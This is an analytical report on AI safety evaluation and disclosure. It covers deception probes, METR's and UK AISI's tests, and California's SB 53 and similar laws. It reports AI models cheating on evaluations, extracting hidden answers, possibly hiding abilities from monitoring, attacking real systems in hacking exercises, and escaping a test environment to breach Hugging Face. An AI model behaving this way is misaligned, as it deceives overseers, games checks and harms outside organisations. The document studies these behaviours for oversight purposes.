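Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal signals. A study they cite found that probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, a million honest responses would produce 10,000 false alarms. Researchers also need examples of known deception to build and check a probe, and a real hidden objective might not resemble them. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it might replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They would combine three methods, run voluntary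 trials with them, and have governments ask for narrower claims if the results can't be reproduced.

### Cheating and suspicion in tests

Testers also have to be sure that the model did the task. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, before its release. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

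| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but strictly speaking, this conclusion did not come from METR's own test. METR based it partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

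Although METR is an independent group, it also had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public material, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

A failed task can mislead as well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. UK AISI noticed because a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. If the model had given up, UK AISI might have recorded the result as evidence of limited ability.

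Models increasingly suspect that they are in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reported this finding.

This is a serious problem for anyone relying on good behaviour in such tests, though the model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of the 96% of runs. It may have considered that it was being tested and rejected the idea, or carried on as it would have anyway. It would help to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, because if it does so just as often there, the test may still be a fair guide.

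Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. It could make the model more careful, more reckless or only more long-winded. Readers therefore can't correct the other alignment scores for it, even roughly.

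A model that treats a situation as a likely test may act recklessly because its actions would have no real consequences. Its test results can therefore look worse than its behaviour in use, as well as better.

UK AISI's tests for sabotage have several of these problems at once. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. However, two of the models often refused to engage with the research, and a run in which a model refuses is a weak test of whether it would sabotage the work. For a later round of sabotage tests, UK AISI lists the models' awareness of being tested and the small number of scenarios among the limits on its results.

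METR found some reassurance in how easy Sol's bad behaviour was to see. The model's cheating was fairly open and was detected, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### What one bad result proves

A confirmed failure shows that a model has an ability, however well or badly the testers searched. Astra's working exploit for a web browser, for example, shows that it can produce one, even if its attempts elsewhere failed. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the testers may have missed the ability or the model may have hidden it. According to Kaur, if a testing procedure would wrongly report a given dangerous output only 1% of the time, a reproduced finding raises the odds that the model can produce that output about a hundredfold.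 A clean run of ordinary test prompts barely lowers those odds, because even a capable model would rarely produce the output by chance.

A bad result can also show what a model is inclined to do. In a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, and with so few runs the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 36%. Even the low end is too high to dismiss the behaviour as a fluke.

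In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to examine the defence that the model thought the people were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

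The 21% is still a rate for one exercise, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and the rate for customers of the public model would presumably be much lower. To estimate the danger in use, a reader would also need to know how often similar situations arise and how often the safeguards would stop the model. Testers also have to read what the model did before they count a result as positive. Some of Sol's apparent successes in METR's tests mainly showed that it was good at finding answers, because it had found the answer instead of solving the task.

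## Do disclosure laws make the reports more informative?

AI companies have usually been free to keep quiet about dangerous abilities they find in their own models. California restricted that freedom with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of its kind, which took effect in January 2026. The legislature wrote in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

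### What California requires

The act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
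|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | Anyone |
| Model report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover risk assessments | By the time of release | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State officials |
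| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials or another suitable authority |

The act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A company can therefore comply fully without publishing anything about discrimination or privacy.

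The act requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards to models that reach them, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of using its models internally. Its model report must summarise the risk assessments it did under that framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. That is more than the Hiroshima questionnaire asks for. But a summary can be very short, and the act doesn't require the details a reader needs to interpret a score, such as the number of trials or which safeguards were on.

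SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This is stricter than the OECD's best-of-knowledge standard, because a company that called a model safe without testing it would have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable.

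Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers. An earlier version of the bill was tougher. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith defence, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

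The attorney general would often need a tip from inside the company, since an outsider can't see whether a test took place. The act protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report violations to the state, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But legislators removed the protection for contractors, who may well do some of the testing.

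### The incentive to write vaguely

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law sets no safety standards of its own, so the standard the state can enforce is the company's own text. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the result to Fortune as a very low floor: a company adopts a plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it, and changes it when it needs to.

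Making promises enforceable gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that ten outside experts will attack every new model for 200 hours before release, while its rival writes that it uses outside experts "where appropriate". If both then bring in three experts for a day, only the first company has broken the law.

The fine alone is probably too small to affect the wording much. Suppose a company expects a one in five chance of breaking a specific promise, and a one in four chance that the state would then fine it the full $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Lawyers may still advise against specific promises because of legal fees and bad publicity. It is also unclear how a court would count violations, so a long-running breach could cost millions.

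*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies commit to in writing. The researchers did the work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

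Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
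| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54% ceiling is more informative than the low scores. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so a young industry was likely to score poorly by that standard. But at least one AI company had already put in writing each provision that counts towards the 54%. The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Companies can copy those arrangements without solving any technical problem, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

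The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Graders sometimes score too high and sometimes too low, and taking the best of 12 scores on each criterion tends to select the ones that are too high. One company's provisions may also not suit another. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third.

These scores can't show that SB 53 made companies vaguer, because the frameworks mostly predate it. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored is from May 2025, four months before the governor signed the act. Companies were already writing vaguely when nobody could fine them for breaking a promise. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. The company removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft thresholds.

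Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, but Stelling and colleagues scored its older, voluntary policy because that was more comprehensive. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for the law, in May 2026. A company that does this can keep detailed commitments in one document and be legally bound to comply with a less detailed one. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and both may have just wanted a text that followed the legal headings. The ban on misleading statements still applies to whatever they publish.

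Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them or whether the procedures work. A company with strong internal practices and a short framework would score badly. On text alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrases. But AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

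### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with several models. Its first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. The group argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

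OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's rules to mean that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, but adds "probably". The Midas Project's strict reading was therefore natural, though not certainly correct.

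OpenAI addressed the point in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

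In the same part of the report, OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a coding benchmark. It also described how it monitored its staff's use of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that because this monitoring was asynchronous, it did not prevent harm well enough to meet the company's own standard for a report on internal safeguards.

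OpenAI handled uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But it found no sign of autonomy in imperfect tests and concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule. The Midas Project similarly objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

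OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said that the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

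California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the case reached court, much would depend on what the rule meant, and any ambiguity would help the company. The good-faith defence in SB 53 covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI would have to show that it did what the framework's text required, even if it had sincerely misread it.

The disagreement came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. The escape makes the safeguards look more important, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI had promised in February.

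Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and a description of its safeguards. The report on GPT-5.3-Codex was unusually candid, and a vaguer one would have given the Midas Project less evidence. SB 53 did little to make the rule public, because OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework voluntarily in April 2025. The act added a possible penalty for not following the framework.

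### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second accusation is about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for the law and published in May 2026. The framework names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its tables define three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation.

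*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead.

| Risk | Tiers in the May framework | What OpenAI published about Astra |
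|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | No tier, but a Critical rating, whose definition nearly matches Tier 3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three | No tier, but results of biology tests |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, but a new set of alignment tests |

For cyber offence, the missing tier hardly matters to a reader, who can infer Tier 3 from the Critical rating.

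Readers would have learned something new from the tier for loss of control. A Tier 1 model shows deceptive behaviour only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra's undetected underperformance in OpenAI's tests might fit Tier 1, because the testers were pushing it to evade monitoring, or Tier 2, because it succeeded. Readers can look at the alignment tests, but they can't tell which tier OpenAI chose.

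It is less clear than the accusation suggests that OpenAI had promised to publish a tier. According to Nolan and Forlini, the company committed to assigning a tier in every category and taking different measures at each tier. But OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the published text describes safeguards in general terms, not tier by tier. The company promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but that promise did not mention tiers.

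The accusation is stronger if it is based on the act, which requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. If it did that for Astra, the tiers were results, and it should arguably have summarised them. If it didn't, it may have broken its own framework, unless the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" excuses it. A court could still decide that publishing equivalent findings under the Preparedness Framework was enough.

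OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit with particular regulations. That is a plausible account of how OpenAI works, but the company has a legal duty to follow the newer document, because it identified that document as its framework for the purposes of SB 53. No official finding on either accusation seems to be public.

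Outsiders noticed the missing tiers because SB 53 had forced OpenAI to publish a framework, which they could compare with the model reports. The Midas Project routinely makes such comparisons. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group does the same translation work that community groups did with American mortgage data, although it is a critic of the companies and looks for failures.

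It is easier to judge whether a company has published a report at all. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the group argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have broken SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. If the model meets the act's definition and has no report, nobody has to interpret words like "practicable" to find a violation. A law that specifies what a report must contain can settle more disputes this way.

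### New York, Illinois and Europe

Other governments have adopted the same basic approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham and Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the act borrows many core duties from the California and New York laws.

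The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office.

| | Public | For the authorities only | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | No |
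| New York | Framework | Incident reports | No yearly audit |
| Illinois | Framework and safety practices | Incident reports | Yearly, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the framework, where necessary | Full framework; model reports; serious incident reports | No yearly audit of compliance |

The EU's regulator gets more information than the public does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its full framework under California law and the public summary of a longer document for the EU. European officials may therefore know things about OpenAI's procedures that a reader in California doesn't.

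Confidential filing also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a company has filed anything. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI adds that the duty to report depends on how one reads a single definition. If a company and the regulator both read it narrowly, nobody else is in a position to object.

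Illinois is the only state to require an outside audit of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large developer will then have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have suitable experience and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, and that the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied.

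An audit of this kind could have helped with both accusations against OpenAI. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company assigned a loss-of-control tier to Astra, and what safeguards it had when its staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex. That would show whether the company followed part of its documented process.

But an auditor who checks compliance with a company's own framework takes the framework's standards as given. A company that promised to test "as appropriate" would pass more easily than one that promised 200 hours of outside testing. The audit could therefore give companies more reason to write vague frameworks, unless the state also requires a minimum level of detail. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which could make the auditor reluctant to find fault.

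Federal politicians are considering something similar. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire licensed auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate across the country. This might change, because the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it.

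### What should stay secret?

Some information about tests and safeguards is dangerous to publish. A list of successful jailbreaks or an exact description of the monitoring system attackers have to avoid would help them. Details of how a company trains or tests a model could also give its competitors the results of expensive research for free.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which they often can't when a company publishes voluntarily. The company makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, and the act doesn't require anyone to review it. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted version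 in a lawsuit, but would need some reason for suspicion to sue, and the evidence might be in the redacted passage.

The legislature went further with filings on internal use and incidents, exempting them from California's public records law. It reasoned that publishing them could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. The act requires no similar report on the risks of internal use, so the public may learn almost nothing from the filings on those risks.

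Giving information only to officials can still reduce risk if they act on it. Officials may get franker summaries, because the company doesn't have to worry about journalists and competitors reading them. The emergency office must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a company to add a safeguard or delay a release. An alarming summary might lead to a phone call, a referral to federal officials or a new bill.

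Opponents of these laws also object to the reporting burden. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of bad AI laws, complaining of excessive paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The point about clarity seems fair, given the arguments over what OpenAI promised and what European companies must report. But California's model report looks like a modest burden, since a company can satisfy the requirement with a system card it would have published anyway. Smaller frontier developers have to supply only basic facts, such as a contact method, the release date and the model's intended uses.

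### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the act's general design. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. California therefore trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence for later laws, so it could be worthwhile even if the early reports are poor.

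That design includes little verification so far. State officials receive documents, but SB 53 creates no programme of inspections, tests or audits. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be. A clear rule on detail would discourage vague frameworks more than a larger fine would, because a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by leaving out its thresholds.

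After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI. These moves may only reflect how few people know the subject well.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes. The company wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

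The request followed the July escape, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily and which had triggered none of California's disclosure rules. Most kinds of critical safety incident in the act involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so a near miss can fall outside the law even when it reveals a great deal about a model.

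OpenAI's proposal would close only part of this gap. It defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own research or shut down another company's systems without exposing any data. A report of another escape would go to the Office of Emergency Services, and unless California also changed its confidentiality rules, the public would see it only as part of an anonymous total.

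## What have outside checks found that company reports did not show?

The easiest way to check a company's promises is to read what else it has published, because that requires no one's permission. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the American government. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

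### Promises and public documents

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company red-teams internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the exercises cover all the risks on the government's list. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 363 of them (76%). They attributed the disagreements partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

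The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may well do more safety work, but large developers also publish more documents, and companies could earn points only for documents. Some of the commitments also hardly suited the other companies, several of which mostly don't develop models.

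A high score on a single commitment can mean very little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-made content, their highest average on any commitment, but many earned the points automatically because they make no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

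The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five earned all three available points. Together, the companies therefore earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

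A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. A company can guard its model weights carefully and publish nothing about it, perhaps because describing the defences would help thieves. A zero is more informative for the commitment to reward people who report flaws, because a reward scheme has to be public to attract many reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

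Companies could keep the commitment on public reporting only by publishing the information. OpenAI missed two of the points for this commitment, which covered reporting its models' limitations and the uses they are suited to. Unless the researchers overlooked a document or scored too strictly, OpenAI did not fully keep the commitment.

The study can't detect false statements, because all its evidence comes from the companies. A company that made up a red-teaming programme and described it well would have earned points for it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they did to meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers the publishing part of this recommendation for the G7's Code of Conduct.

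### The test escape of July 2026

Sometimes an accident tests a company's claims. In April 2025, OpenAI answered the Hiroshima questionnaire's question about secure testing by writing that it conducts certain types of testing in environments that "meet high security standards". It said it uses these environments particularly for pre-release models, tests with sensitive data, and red-teaming that needs a controlled setting. It listed access restricted to authorised users, audit logs and security monitoring as safeguards.

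Fifteen months later, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made this public on 21 July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the models had done it to cheat on an evaluation.

In a 28 July update on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the test environment had given the models no direct internet access, and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that, by the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the models affected more outside organisations and services than it first reported.

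On 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported details from OpenAI's technical report. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They had also entered OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. One step in the internal breach took place on 19 July, two days before the announcement. According to the headline, OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

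This does not show that the 2025 answer was false. OpenAI was describing its practice at the time, and the environment that failed may not have existed yet. The answer covered only certain types of testing, and OpenAI did not promise that no model could get out. It called the environments secure "according to our internal standards", which it did not spell out. A setup that would have easily held the models of April 2025 may not have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol.

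The escape shows how little a reader could have learned from OpenAI's answer to the OECD. The safeguards OpenAI listed mostly cover who may enter the environment and how their activity there is recorded. They don't show whether the environment could contain a model that tried to get out, and the OECD didn't ask about that. The 2026 environment had no direct internet access, a relevant safeguard that OpenAI could have truthfully reported the day before the models got around it.

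To judge containment, a reader would need test results, such as how long skilled attackers tried to escape the environment, what help they had, and whether they succeeded. The tests would need to be repeated regularly, because each new model may be better at escaping than the last.

Anthropic began disclosing incidents of its own on 30 July. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been led to believe they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The UK AISI exercise with Mythos 5 was a separate incident. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

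An outsider could have prevented Anthropic's failure much more easily than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models got past a barrier by finding a flaw that nobody knew about, and an inspector would probably have missed it too. At Anthropic, the barrier was missing, which an inspector could have discovered by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

Anthropic and Meta both came forward in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Perhaps OpenAI's experience prompted them to search their own records, or perhaps it was less embarrassing to admit such a thing once a competitor had done so. Accidents are a haphazard check because outsiders learn only of failures that somebody noticed and disclosed, and don't know how many others there were.

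### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access when it examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

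From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal figures on how efficiently it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

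METR published two documents on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

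The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The private and public versions differed mainly in how certain they sounded. According to Brinsa, the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. The public version left out that possibility. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative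 than "less than two".

A figure of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was literally accurate, but the estimate was far too rough to show whether the true factor was above or below two. METR's own later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the August figure was about as uncertain, the chance that the true factor was already above two was a little under one half, which most readers wouldn't expect from the phrase "less than a factor of 2".

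METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed. Shortly afterwards, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. METR's review may have contributed to that statement, but Anthropic was also working on its own analysis.

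In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A reader of the public report could have raised some of the same objections, but it helps to have reviewers who know how such surveys go wrong.

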